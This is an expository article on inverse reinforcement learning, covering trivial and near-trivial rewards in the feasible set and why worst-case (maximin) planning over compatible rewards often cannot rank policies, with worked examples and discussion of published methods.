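# Trivial rewards in the feasible set and why naive worst-case planning over rewards gives no guidance

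## Demonstrations, compatible rewards and worst-case planning

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which is a rule that scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that gets a high score. Writing such a rule by hand is often hard. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people find it awkward to describe their intent and much easier to show what they take to be the right behaviour. The designer can therefore collect demonstrations from an expert, usually a person, and infer a reward from them.

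Demonstrations almost never identify a single reward. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, and a few explain any behaviour. A cautious planner who cannot tell which candidate is the true reward might try to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. Whether this gives the planner any guidance depends on which rewards are in the feasible set.

### Policies, returns and occupancies

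The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a start state s₀, transition probabilities p(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1), and a reward function r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The environment is everything in the model except the reward. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s.

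The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that it collects on average:

J_r(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return.

A second way of writing the return separates the behaviour from the reward. Let the occupancy d_π(s,a) be the discounted share of time that π spends taking action a in state s:

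d_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor (1−γ) is there because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1−γ), so that with it the shares sum to one. Now take the return and, instead of adding up step by step, add up by state and action. Each pair (s,a) contributes its reward times the discounted number of visits to it, and so

J_r(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a} d_π(s,a) r(s,a)

The return depends on the policy and the environment only through d_π, and the reward only supplies the weights, so the return is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the return of every policy, and adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy. Most of the problems with worst-case planning follow from this linearity.

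### The feasible set

An inverse reinforcement learning problem specifies the environment and the expert's policy π_E, but not the reward. It also requires an assumption about how the expert's behaviour relates to the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the expert is exactly optimal. Others assume that the expert is nearly optimal, or chooses better actions more often but not always the best one. None of these assumptions determines the reward uniquely. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that the ambiguity remains even when the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly, so collecting more demonstrations of the same kind does not remove it.

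What the learner can recover is the feasible set: all the rewards consistent with the demonstrations. For an exactly optimal expert,

R = { r : J_r(π_E) = max_π J_r(π) }

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, describe the rewards in the feasible set as equally plausible candidates for the true reward. The demonstrations give no reason to rank one above another.

That definition tests a reward without showing what the rewards in the set look like. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, gave a formula that generates them. A reward makes the expert optimal from every state exactly when it has the form

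r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) V(s') + A(s,a)

where V assigns any number at all to each state, and A is zero on the actions the expert takes and zero or negative on the actions the expert avoids.

When an agent acts in state s, the two terms in V add V(s) to its reward and subtract the discounted value of V at the next state. The following step adds that same value back and subtracts the discounted value for the state after. Over a whole run, everything cancels except V(s₀), which every policy receives. Researchers call this part reward shaping. It changes the individual rewards, sometimes drastically, without changing which policy is better.

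A(s,a) is the advantage, meaning what the agent gains or loses by taking a once in state s and then following the expert, compared with following the expert from the start. An optimal expert leaves nothing to gain, which is why A is never positive. Put together, the terms give the return of any policy as

J_r(π) = V(s₀) + (1/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a} d_π(s,a) A(s,a)

The sum is zero for the expert and at most zero for every other policy, so the expert is optimal for any choice of V and A. Conversely, given a reward under which the expert is optimal from every state, let V(s) be the expert's return starting from s. The value of taking a and then following the expert is r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a)V(s'). Subtracting V(s) gives the advantage, and solving for r(s,a) recovers the formula.

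The smallest possible case makes a useful check. Someone has a drink every morning, and each morning is the same: one state, two actions, tea and coffee, both leading back to the same state. The expert always takes tea. With a single state, V is one number v, and the formula gives

r(tea) = (1−γ)v and r(coffee) = (1−γ)v + A(coffee), with A(coffee) ≤ 0

Since v can be anything, the reward for tea can be any number, and the reward for coffee can be any number no higher than that. This matches the common-sense conclusion that the drinker likes tea at least as much as coffee. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the rewards are 1 for tea and 0.4 for coffee. Then v = 10 and A(coffee) = −0.6. A policy that tosses a coin each morning has an occupancy of one half on each drink and a return of 10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 7. The formula with V and A gives the same return, 10 + 10 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = 7.

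This feasible set includes the rewards of someone who loves tea, of someone who detests both drinks but detests coffee slightly more, and of someone who is indifferent and drinks tea out of habit.

Two features of the tea case hold generally. First, watching the expert produced an inequality but no equation. For any expert who takes one definite action in each state, V and A together have as many free numbers as the reward has entries, so the demonstrations narrow the space of rewards to a region of the same dimension. Second, this region is unbounded, because for any reward in it, the region also contains every positive multiple of that reward and the reward plus any constant.

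The two definitions differ slightly. The formula describes rewards that make the expert optimal from every state, including states the expert never enters. The definition by return requires only that the expert do as well as possible from the start. Lazzati and colleagues prefer this definition because a demonstration does not show what the expert would do elsewhere. Their set is larger and contains every reward the formula generates, so the rewards that cause difficulty below are feasible under either definition.

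### The reward that is always a solution

Ng and Russell saw at once that one solution, a reward of zero everywhere, is useless. Under this reward, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's, whatever the expert did. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a lay introduction to the subject, calls solutions of this kind "just silly", but the definition of the problem doesn't exclude them.

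In Ng and Russell's version the reward depends on the state alone, and the actions carry labels such that the expert takes action a₁ everywhere. Write P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a. The expert is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R lists the value of each state to someone who follows the expert, and the bracket in front compares where a₁ leads with where a leads. The inequality therefore requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to states worth at least as much. If R is zero, all states are worth nothing and the comparison is a tie. If R is any other constant the states are all worth the same, and it is a tie again, which is why *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) lists the constant vectors among the trivial solutions. (They are not the only rewards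 with this property.)

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, from the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, the one that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. For each reward R, they added up the gaps in value between the expert's action and the next best action across all states, then subtracted a penalty λ Σ|R(s)|, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. They chose the R with the highest total. The size of the reward must be capped (Brown University lecture slides, 2024), because otherwise multiplying R by ten would multiply a positive total by ten, and there would be no highest total. The result is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

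The zero reward scores zero under this objective, so any reward whose gaps outweigh its penalty beats it, although the zero reward wins if λ is high enough. This is a sensible way to pick one informative reward from the set, but it is only a preference among candidates. The flat rewards remain just as consistent with the demonstrations, and the true reward may not be the one with the widest gaps. Later methods turned the preference for a wide gap into a requirement.

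### Why plan for the worst reward

The case for inferring a reward is strongest when the new agent has to act in a different environment from the expert's. In the same environment, copying the expert's policy would be enough, since that policy is already optimal under the true reward. Metelli and colleagues see the main advantage over cloning as transfer, because a reward, unlike a copied policy, can be used in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of demonstrations recorded in a simulator for a machine that will run in the real world, where the dynamics differ and extra constraints may apply.

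The expert acts in a demonstration environment, and the new policy will act in a target environment. The two environments may differ in their transition probabilities, start state or allowed behaviour.

Suppose the morning menu had also included water, the expert still always took tea, and the target environment has no tea. The expert's policy can't be followed there, and the feasible set gives little more guidance. It contains rewards that put coffee far above water and rewards that put water far above coffee, because the demonstrations show only that neither beats tea. Metelli and colleagues describe the general problem in much the same way, noting that an observer who sees the expert take an action learns that it was optimal but not how much worse the others were. Rewards that are all compatible with the demonstrations can therefore make opposite policies optimal in the target environment.

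Most algorithms pick one reward from the feasible set and plan as though it were the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that the chosen reward is generally not the true one, so the policy that is best for it may perform very badly under the true reward. They also object that the method gives no estimate of how badly. The planner could instead average over the candidate rewards, but that requires weights, and the setting provides none because the planner knows only that the true reward is in the set.

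Because the true reward is in the feasible set, the loss under it cannot exceed the largest loss under any reward in the set, whatever the planner deploys. Lazzati and Metelli therefore recommend the choice whose largest possible loss is smallest. For planning, they define loss as the shortfall from the best return achievable under the same reward, and they restrict rewards to between 0 and 1.

A more naive planner would skip the comparison with the best achievable return, and the restriction on size, and apply the same reasoning to the return itself. The objective is then the maximin return:

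maximise over π the value of min_{r ∈ R} J_r(π)

The demonstration environment determines R, and J_r(π) is the return in the target environment. (Because R is unbounded there may be no lowest return, only returns that fall without limit; the minimum then counts as minus infinity.) For each policy, the inner minimum is a floor, and the return under the true reward r_E can never be below it:

J_{r_E}(π) ≥ min_{r ∈ R} J_r(π)

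Maximin planning chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return. This guarantees a minimum return without requiring probabilities or a guess about which candidate reward is right, but it can separate two policies only if their worst-case returns differ. The minimum is taken over the whole feasible set, which includes the drinker who does not care and the one who detests everything on the menu, so maximin may not favor any policy.

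## Rewards that make every policy optimal

A reward is trivial in a given environment if every policy has the same return under it, which makes every policy optimal. The indifferent drinker's reward is one example. Zero and constant rewards are the familiar examples, but most trivial rewards look nothing like them. They can reward one action highly and penalize another heavily, yet still give every policy the same return.

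### Which rewards are trivial

Every reward that makes the expert optimal from every state consists of a part built from V and an advantage part A. Setting A to zero everywhere leaves

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) V(s')

This is pure reward shaping, so every policy has return V(s₀).

There are no other trivial rewards. Suppose all policies tie from every state, and let V(s) be the return they share from state s. Taking action a in s and then behaving in any way at all must also give V(s), so r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s'|s,a)V(s') = V(s), and solving for r(s,a) gives the formula again. (If the policies only have to tie from the start state, they still tie from every state that some policy can reach, because otherwise a policy could go there and do better or worse. Rewards in unreachable states can be anything, and the rest of this section ignores them.)

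The trivial rewards form a linear subspace, because adding two of them or multiplying one by any number gives another. Different choices of V give different rewards, so the subspace has one dimension per state. With 100 states and four actions, it takes 400 numbers to specify a general reward but only 100 to specify a trivial one. Choosing V = 0 gives the zero reward, and choosing V = c/(1−γ) in every state gives the constant reward c. The tea example has only one state, so its only trivial rewards are the constants.

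The formula does not depend on the expert, so the same trivial rewards belong to every expert's feasible set, including that of an expert who does the exact opposite. A reward is trivial exactly when both it and its negative are compatible with the demonstrations. If the expert's return is the highest achievable under both r and −r, then it is both the highest and the lowest under r, so every other policy must have the same return.

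### What happens when the dynamics change

Each month, a saver is either out of a savings scheme or in it, and can stay or switch. With γ = 0.9, V(out) = 0 and V(in) = 10, the formula gives the rewards below. In the target environment, the scheme automatically enrols anyone who stays out, free of charge.

| Action | Reward | Next state in the demonstration environment | Next state in the target environment |
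|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | out | in |
| Join | −9 | in | in |
| Stay in | 1 | in | in |
| Leave | 10 | out | out |

In the demonstration environment, the scheme is exactly fair. Joining costs 9. Leaving the next month pays 10, and staying in forever pays 1 a month. Both are worth 9 when discounted to the month of joining. So a saver who starts outside gets a return of zero whatever they do, and we learn nothing from watching them about whether this is their reward.

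In the target environment, the same rewards give policies very different returns. A saver who always switches still pays 9 to join and has a return of zero. One who always stays joins for free and then collects 1 a month, for a return of 9. The best policy is to wait for free enrolment, leave, and wait again. This yields 0, 10, 0, 10 and so on, for a return of 9/(1 − 0.81), or about 47.4.

The general calculation is short. Write p' for the new transition probabilities, and add and subtract γ Σ p'(s'|s,a)V(s') in the formula for r:

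r(s,a) = [ V(s) − γ Σ_{s'} p'(s'|s,a) V(s') ] + γ Σ_{s'} ( p'(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,a) ) V(s')

The bracket is trivial under the new dynamics. The last term is a bonus or penalty for each action whose consequences have changed. It is 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9 for staying out and zero for the other three actions. The best policy collects this 9 every second month, which gives the same 47.4.

V was arbitrary, so we could also have chosen V(in) = −10. All the rewards then change sign. Every policy still ties in the demonstration environment, but the best policy in the target environment becomes the worst. Multiplying V by a thousand multiplies the gaps between policies there by a thousand, so a policy's regret after transfer can grow without limit.

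If V is the same in every state, the last term vanishes, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Constant rewards are therefore trivial under all dynamics, at least in tasks that never end. No other rewards have this property, provided the agent has at least two actions. If two actions in the same state have different rewards, the one with the higher reward is better under dynamics where both lead to the same state. If the reward depends only on the state and differs between two states, then under dynamics where one action leads permanently to the first state and another leads permanently to the second, the action that leads to the higher-reward state is better.

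A trivial reward can stop being trivial only if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Changing the start state or banning some actions leaves every trivial reward trivial. A change in the transition probabilities matters only because the reward is a function of state and action alone, so its formula includes the old probabilities. If the reward could also depend on the next state, it could be V(s) − γV(s'), which cancels along every run whatever the transition probabilities are.

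### More demonstrations do not remove the constants

Lazzati and colleagues note that demonstrations of the same reward in several environments shrink the feasible set, and some of the rewards this removes are trivial in the first environment. Suppose the saver moves to the scheme with free enrolment and still switches every month. Under the rewards in the table, this behaviour returns zero when 47.4 was available, so these rewards are no longer compatible with the demonstrations.

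The constants survive any number of such tests. Under a constant, all policies tie in any never-ending discounted environment, so whatever the expert does there is optimal. The next environment gives the same result, and so does the thousandth. Optimality only requires the expert to do at least as well as everyone else, and a tie is enough. (Models in which an indifferent expert would choose at random are different, because always choosing tea then counts as evidence against indifference.)

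Sometimes the zero reward is the only feasible one. In a proof about how much data a learner needs, Lazzati and colleagues use a one-step task with two actions. The learner assumes that the first action is worth the same number θ in every state and the second is worth zero. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, any θ from 0 to 1 is compatible with that behavior. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, θ must be at most zero because of that state and at least zero because of the others, so only the zero reward remains. An empty feasible set would have been a useful sign that the assumption about θ was too narrow, but the set is never empty because it always contains the zero reward.

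### Tasks that can end

The argument about constant rewards assumed that the task never ends. Many tasks end, often when the agent reaches a goal, and in those tasks the agent's choices affect how many rewards it collects.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world, where an agent moves from square to square and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The best policy is to take the shortest path. If the reward is 1 per step instead, the best policy is to stay away from the goal. Both rewards are constant, but they make opposite behaviour optimal. The paper's argument leaves out discounting, but constant rewards still favour some policies over others when discounting is included. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step, finishing in two steps gives a return of −1.9, finishing in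 ten gives about −6.5, and never finishing gives −10.

A constant reward is not trivial when the agent can affect the length of the task, and demonstrations can then rule some constants out. An expert who heads straight for the goal rules out a reward of +1 per step, but not −1 or 0. Adding a constant to a reward that is compatible with the demonstrations can also make it incompatible, which cannot happen in a task that never ends. Knox and colleagues point out that adding a constant does not change which policies are optimal if every run from a given state has the same length.

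Trivial rewards still exist in tasks that end, but V must be zero once the task ends because the reward is zero from then on. If V is 10 in every other state and γ = 0.9, the formula gives a reward of 1 for each ordinary step and 10 for the step that ends the task. Finishing in two steps then gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, finishing in three gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10, and never finishing also gives 10. This reward is specific to one set of dynamics because it depends on which actions end the task. Only the zero reward is trivial under all dynamics here, but that is enough for every feasible set to contain a reward under which the expert is indifferent between all policies.

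Knox and colleagues studied a different kind of evidence, in which people compare two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. If people judge clips by total reward, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the comparison cannot reveal the constant. The constant can still determine whether the agent should seek the goal or avoid it. They report that reward learning that assumed people judge by total reward performed catastrophically in grid worlds with episodes that end, until they added a stopgap. A demonstration of a complete run is more informative about the constant, because it shows whether the expert wanted the task to end.

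### Rewards that are almost trivial

It would be natural to delete the trivial rewards from the feasible set and carry on with the rest. This does not work. Define the spread of a reward as the gap between the highest and lowest returns that any policy can achieve under it:

D(r) = max_π J_r(π) − min_π J_r(π)

A trivial reward has a spread of zero, and a near-trivial reward has a spread of at most some small ε > 0. The return is linear in the reward, so multiplying a reward r by a positive number α multiplies its spread by α. If r is compatible with the demonstrations, so is αr. We can therefore make any compatible reward near-trivial by scaling it down, however small ε is.

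In the tea example with γ = 0.9, rewards of 1 for tea and 0.4 for coffee give returns between 4 and 10, a spread of 6. Rewards of 0.001 and 0.0004 express the same preference with a spread of 0.006. Both reward functions are compatible, and they remain compatible however close to zero we scale them. Adding any trivial reward to the scaled-down one keeps it compatible and leaves its spread unchanged, so there are near-trivial rewards arbitrarily close to every trivial one.

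Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one still allows near-trivial rewards. If tea has a reward of 0.001 and the alternative 0.0004, tea is the unique best choice, but choosing the alternative loses only 0.0006. Lazzati and colleagues encounter this problem when they ask which learned rewards can safely be given to a planning algorithm. A reward that merely makes the expert's policy optimal may make an arbitrary other policy optimal too. A reward that makes the expert's policy uniquely optimal avoids this, but in practice algorithms find only approximately optimal policies, and under some rewards, including near-trivial ones, every policy is approximately optimal.

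### Two definitions that let trivial rewards in

Researchers have changed the definition of the feasible set to cope with missing data, and one cautious version contains very little except rewards that make every policy optimal. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study a learner who has two sets of recordings and cannot collect more. One set shows the expert, and the other shows a different policy and how the environment responds to it. The learner knows nothing about the parts of the environment that neither policy visited. A cautious learner might therefore keep only the rewards that would be compatible with the expert's behavior whatever those unseen parts are like.

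The paper first applies this idea to the definition by return, which concerns only how well the expert does from the start. An appendix then applies it to the older definition of the feasible set, which requires the expert to be optimal in every state, and the result is much bleaker. Suppose that at every step of a fixed-length task there is at least one state that the recordings never reach. The expert might do anything in that state, so a reward is certain to be compatible only if every action there is optimal. The dynamics there are also unknown. Any two actions might lead to the same next state, so they must have equal immediate rewards to tie. They might instead lead to any two different states, so all states at the next step must have the same value.

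Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli call the surviving rewards "almost-constant". At each step after the first, every action in the unseen states and the expert's actions in the seen states all have the same reward. At the first step, this reward may depend on the starting state. Other actions in the seen states can have any reward up to that value. Some of these rewards are non-trivial because they penalise departures from the expert in the seen states. But in each unseen state they give every action the same reward, so at most they favour copying the expert.

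This result comes from uncertainty about the dynamics combined with the older definition's requirement that the expert be optimal even in states it never entered, which forces all actions in those states to tie. The preferred definition, based on return, has no such requirement. A milder version of the problem remains if the learner has only recordings of the expert. An action the expert never took might lead to the same place as the expert's action, so a reward is certain to be compatible only if it gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward. The learner therefore cannot represent an expert who gives up immediate reward for a larger reward later. It can do so once the recordings show where the action with the higher immediate reward leads, provided that this differs from where the expert's action leads.

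The other definition replaces the yes-or-no test with a score. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues score a reward by how far the expert falls short of the best return under it:

C(r) = max_π J_r(π) − J_r(π_E)

A score of zero is perfect. For example, if an expert chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup, a reward of 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup scores 0.01 when it gives the muffin 0.99, and 1 when it gives the muffin 0. The feasible set excludes both rewards, but the first is much closer to the truth, and its lower score reflects this.

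But the zero reward and every other trivial reward also have a perfect score, because the best return and the expert's return are equal. Shrinking a bad reward also improves its score. The paper notes that adding a constant to a reward leaves the score unchanged, while multiplying the reward by α multiplies the score by α. If we divide the second reward above by a thousand, so that the cake is worth 0.001 and the other two nothing, it scores 0.001, ten times better than the reward that nearly got the muffin right. A learner who accepts every score up to some positive threshold will therefore accept any reward that is scaled down enough, even one that ranks the expert's choice last. The paper keeps each entry of the reward between −1 and 1, but that only stops rewards from being too large. The score is more useful for comparing candidates that already have a similar scale.

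The paper also considers dividing the expert's return by the best return, which makes the scale of the reward irrelevant. This ratio is defined only for rewards that are never negative and have a best return above zero. That excludes the zero reward, but every positive constant still gets the maximum ratio of 1. Adding a constant to every entry of a reward can also change its ratio. The muffin reward with 0.99 has a ratio of 0.99, and the bad one has a ratio of 0. Adding 100 to each entry of the bad one raises its ratio to 100/101, slightly above 0.99.

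## Why maximising the worst-case return gives no guidance

Maximin ranks policies only by their lowest return over the feasible set. If a trivial reward gives the lowest return in the set, every policy has that same worst case, so maximin cannot rank them. In tasks that never end, this happens whether or not the rewards are bounded.

### Proofs for unbounded and bounded rewards

Suppose first that rewards can be any numbers. Setting V(s) = v in every state and A = 0 gives the constant reward (1−γ)v, which is compatible with any expert and gives every policy a return of v. Since v can be minus a thousand or minus a million,

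min_{r ∈ R} J_r(π) = −∞ for every policy π

Constant rewards are trivial under all dynamics when the task never ends, so the proof covers the target environment too.

A similar argument works for tasks that end. V must be zero after the end, and setting it to v everywhere else gives each action a reward of v(1 − γq), where q is the probability that the task continues after that action in the demonstration environment. Since 1 − γq is at least 1 − γ, when v is negative the reward for every step is at most (1 − γ)v, whatever the target dynamics are. Even a policy that finishes in one step therefore has a return of at most (1 − γ)v, which falls without limit as v decreases.

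The obvious response is to bound the rewards. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli keep every entry between −1 and 1, because without a bound even the worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy. For the maximin return, a bound replaces minus infinity with a finite number but leaves the tie in place. Let every reward lie between −b and b, in a task that never ends. No policy can do worse than collect −b at every step, so

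J_r(π) ≥ −b/(1−γ) for every π and every admitted r

The constant reward −b is the lowest the bounds allow and is compatible with the demonstrations. Under it, every policy has a return of −b/(1−γ), so this is every policy's worst-case return. In the tea example, with b = 1 and γ = 0.9, always drinking tea, always drinking coffee and tossing a coin all have a worst-case return of −10.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in the work of Lazzati and Metelli on partial identifiability, no return can be negative. The zero reward then gives every policy its worst case, a return of zero. (It does not have this effect on regret, which is their objective.)

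When a task can end, maximin is always vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1, but it can still give some guidance for rewards between −1 and 1. The zero reward still gives every policy the same return. The constant −b, however, is no longer trivial, and an expert who takes a long route may rule it out.

### The general condition

A reward that is trivial in the target environment gives every policy the same return there. If the feasible set contains such a reward, and no policy gets a lower return under any other reward in the set, then every policy has the same worst-case return and maximin cannot distinguish between them.

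Conversely, if the set is bounded and includes its boundary, maximin is vacuous only if the set contains such a reward. Suppose every policy has the same worst-case return c, and let r* be the worst reward for the policy that chooses uniformly at random among all actions in every state. This random policy's return under r* is c, and no policy's return under r* is below c. The random policy takes every action sometimes, so its occupancy mixes a small share of any policy π's occupancy with a large share of some other policy's. Returns are linear in occupancy, so if π's return under r* were above c, the random policy's would be too. Every policy therefore has a return of exactly c under r*, which makes r* trivial. Since c is every policy's worst case, it is also the floor.

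A trivial reward above the floor does less damage. If its return is c₀, then

worst case of π = min( c₀, worst case of π over the other rewards )

The trivial reward caps the worst-case return at c₀. Policies that would otherwise have a worst case above c₀ all tie at c₀, and those below it keep their order. Maximin can therefore still be used to avoid policies that might do very badly, but not to choose among the rest.

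If c₀ is zero, the planner can distinguish policies only by their possible losses. Suppose three policies have worst-case returns of −3, 5 and 8 before we add the zero reward to the feasible set. Adding it changes these returns to −3, 0 and 0. The planner still avoids the first policy but no longer prefers the third to the second.

### Two routes

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes planning for the worst reward consistent with an expert's behaviour. It explains the idea with a grid in which an agent can take a top or bottom route, and there are two candidate rewards, w₁ and w₂. The top route earns 100 under w₁ and 70 under w₂, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. The expert takes the top route.

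Huang and colleagues allow the expert to fall short of the best return by up to ε, which here is 25. The expert is optimal under w₁ and falls short by 20 under w₂, so both rewards are consistent with the demonstration. Maximin picks the bottom route, whose worst-case return is 90, compared with 70 for the top route. They contrast this with apprenticeship learning, which aims to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward. That rule picks the top route, because the bottom route earns 10 less than the expert under w₁.

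Choosing the bottom route is sensible if w₁, w₂ and their weighted averages are the only candidates. But the tolerance also allows other rewards. If a reward gives the same return on both routes, the expert has no shortfall, so that reward is consistent. Scaling w₂ down by some factor shrinks the expert's shortfall of 20 by the same factor, so the smaller version is consistent too. The table shows the worst cases when such rewards are added to the set.

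| Rewards added to w₁ and w₂ | Worst case, top route | Worst case, bottom route | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 90 | Bottom |
| One that pays 80 on both routes | 70 | 80 | Bottom |
| One that pays 60 on both routes | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| The zero reward | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| w₁ and w₂ divided by 100 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Bottom |
| w₁ and w₂ multiplied by every number between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |

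The reward that gives 80 lowers the bottom route's worst-case return but doesn't change the choice. The reward that gives 60 is below both original worst cases, so the two routes tie.

In the last row, the set does not contain the zero reward or any other trivial reward. The returns of both routes are always positive, but they can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the worst-case return of each route is zero, a limit that no single reward reaches. Deleting the trivial rewards therefore does not restore the preference for the bottom route. That preference originally arose because the weights in a weighted average add up to one, which keeps the size of the reward fixed, whereas the definition of consistency lets it vary.

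### Planning against the worst consistent reward

In the full method, each state has k features, which are numbers between 0 and 1, such as whether the state is grass or water. The reward of a state is the weighted sum w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features and w the unknown weights, each between −1 and 1. Let Ψ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π. The return of π is then w·Ψ(π), and Huang and colleagues define the consistent rewards by

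P = { w : w·Ψ(π_E) ≥ w·Ψ(π) − ε for every policy π }

They call P the consistent reward polytope (a polytope is a region with flat sides). Each policy contributes one inequality. Several experts can contribute inequalities to the same set, even if they acted in different environments, as long as the features mean the same thing in each. The planner can also start from known inequalities about the weights, or require the expert to achieve a share 1−ε of the best return instead of coming within ε of it.

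The weight vector w = 0 satisfies every inequality, because 0 ≥ −ε. Any consistent vector remains consistent when shrunk towards zero. Huang and colleagues use this second fact in a proof about planners that solve each task only approximately, where they scale down a slightly inconsistent vector to make it consistent.

The planner then looks for the policy that maximises the minimum of w·Ψ(π) over P. This is a game between the planner, who chooses a policy, and an imagined opponent, who chooses the consistent weights that are worst for that policy. Each may have exponentially many basic choices, so listing them is impractical. The paper gives two algorithms that avoid doing so, both of which rely on an ordinary planning algorithm to find the best policy for given weights.

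The exact algorithm tests a candidate w by finding the best policy under it. If that policy beats the expert by more than ε, w is inconsistent, and the comparison gives an inequality that separates w from P. Otherwise w is in P. A similar test checks whether some policy can achieve a proposed list of feature totals. The ellipsoid method, a standard technique in optimisation, uses the violated inequalities to shrink the region that can contain the solution. Given an exact planner that runs in polynomial time, the algorithm finds the maximin policy in polynomial time, but it is slow in practice.

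The faster algorithm, follow the perturbed leader, plays the game repeatedly. In each round, the planner computes the best policy for the sum of the opponent's past weights plus some random noise. The opponent picks the consistent weights that are worst for the sum of the planner's past feature totals, also with noise. After T rounds, the final policy picks one of the T policies at random and follows it. With probability at least 1−2ξ, its return under every w in P is at least

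maximin value − k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T

For five features, 5,000 rounds and a probability of 90 per cent, the subtracted term is about 4.6, and halving it requires four times as many rounds.

Both guarantees are relative to the maximin value. If every policy's worst-case return equals that value, every policy satisfies both guarantees perfectly, and the algorithms can return any policy. This can happen with features like those in the experiments. Suppose the task never ends and exactly one feature equals 1 in each state, as when each square has one type of terrain. The vector with −1 in every position then gives a constant reward of −1. This vector belongs to P whatever the expert did, and it gives every policy the lowest possible return. With γ = 0.95, every policy has a worst-case return of −20.

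### The unseen terrain

In the grid-world experiment, however, the method does lead to sensible choices. The expert acts in a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain in equal shares. Huang and colleagues draw the terrain rewards at random between −0.5 and 0, and the goal has a reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.95 and the tolerance ε is 0.5. The new policy acts in a 50 × 50 grid with five types of terrain in equal shares, including a red one that never appeared in the demonstration.

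For the main comparison, they computed an expert policy for terrain rewards of −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. They ran the perturbed-leader algorithm for 5,000 rounds and averaged the policies from the last 2,500. The baseline planner received the correct rewards for the four familiar types and a random reward between −1 and 0 for red. Over 100 runs, the maximin policy never crossed red, while the baseline sometimes did. The maximin policy also divided its time among the familiar types in roughly the same proportions as the expert.

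Adding a 10 per cent chance of moving in a random direction at each step made the maximin policy keep further away from red. It still ended up there occasionally, but much less often than the baseline. The comparison measures how much of each path crosses each terrain. It does not show that avoiding red gives a higher return, because that depends on red's true reward.

Huang and colleagues do not discuss why there is no tie even though P contains the zero vector, so the explanation here is an inference from their set-up.

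Much of the guidance comes from the goal. The paper describes the features as indicators of terrain, which suggests that the goal's reward of 10 is fixed and only the terrain weights are uncertain. If so, the zero vector still gives a nontrivial reward, under which the agent does not mind what it walks on but wants to reach the goal, and sooner rather than later because of discounting.

No policy in the demonstration grid can step on red, so the red weight drops out of every inequality and can be anything between −1 and 1. In the worst case, a path gets −1 for each red square it crosses, while a path that avoids red is unaffected by this uncertainty. The demonstration also limits how bad the familiar terrain can be. For example, if every familiar square had a reward of −1, an expert who took a long detour to stay on pleasant terrain would fall more than 0.5 short of the best return.

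A small calculation shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose each familiar square has a reward of −0.1. A short path crosses one familiar square and then two red ones before the goal, and a long path crosses five familiar squares. With γ = 0.95 and a red weight of w, their returns are

short path: −0.1 + (0.95 + 0.95²)w + 0.95³ × 10 ≈ 8.47 + 1.85w

long path: −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁴) + 0.95⁵ × 10 ≈ 7.29

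If w = −1, the short path returns 6.62, so maximin takes the long one. The returns differ even when all terrain weights are zero, at 8.57 for the short path and 7.74 for the long one. But if only the middle square of the short path is red, its worst case is 7.43 and maximin crosses the red square. How far the planner will go to avoid unfamiliar terrain therefore depends on the assumed limit of −1 and on how much the detour reduces the return.

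If the goal's reward were uncertain too, the zero vector would give zero reward everywhere, so no path's worst-case return could exceed zero. The planner could then compare paths only by their possible losses.

The choice of maps also helped. Huang and colleagues kept only maps on which the planning algorithm finds a way to the goal under every consistent reward. This excludes maps on which some consistent reward would make avoiding the goal better.

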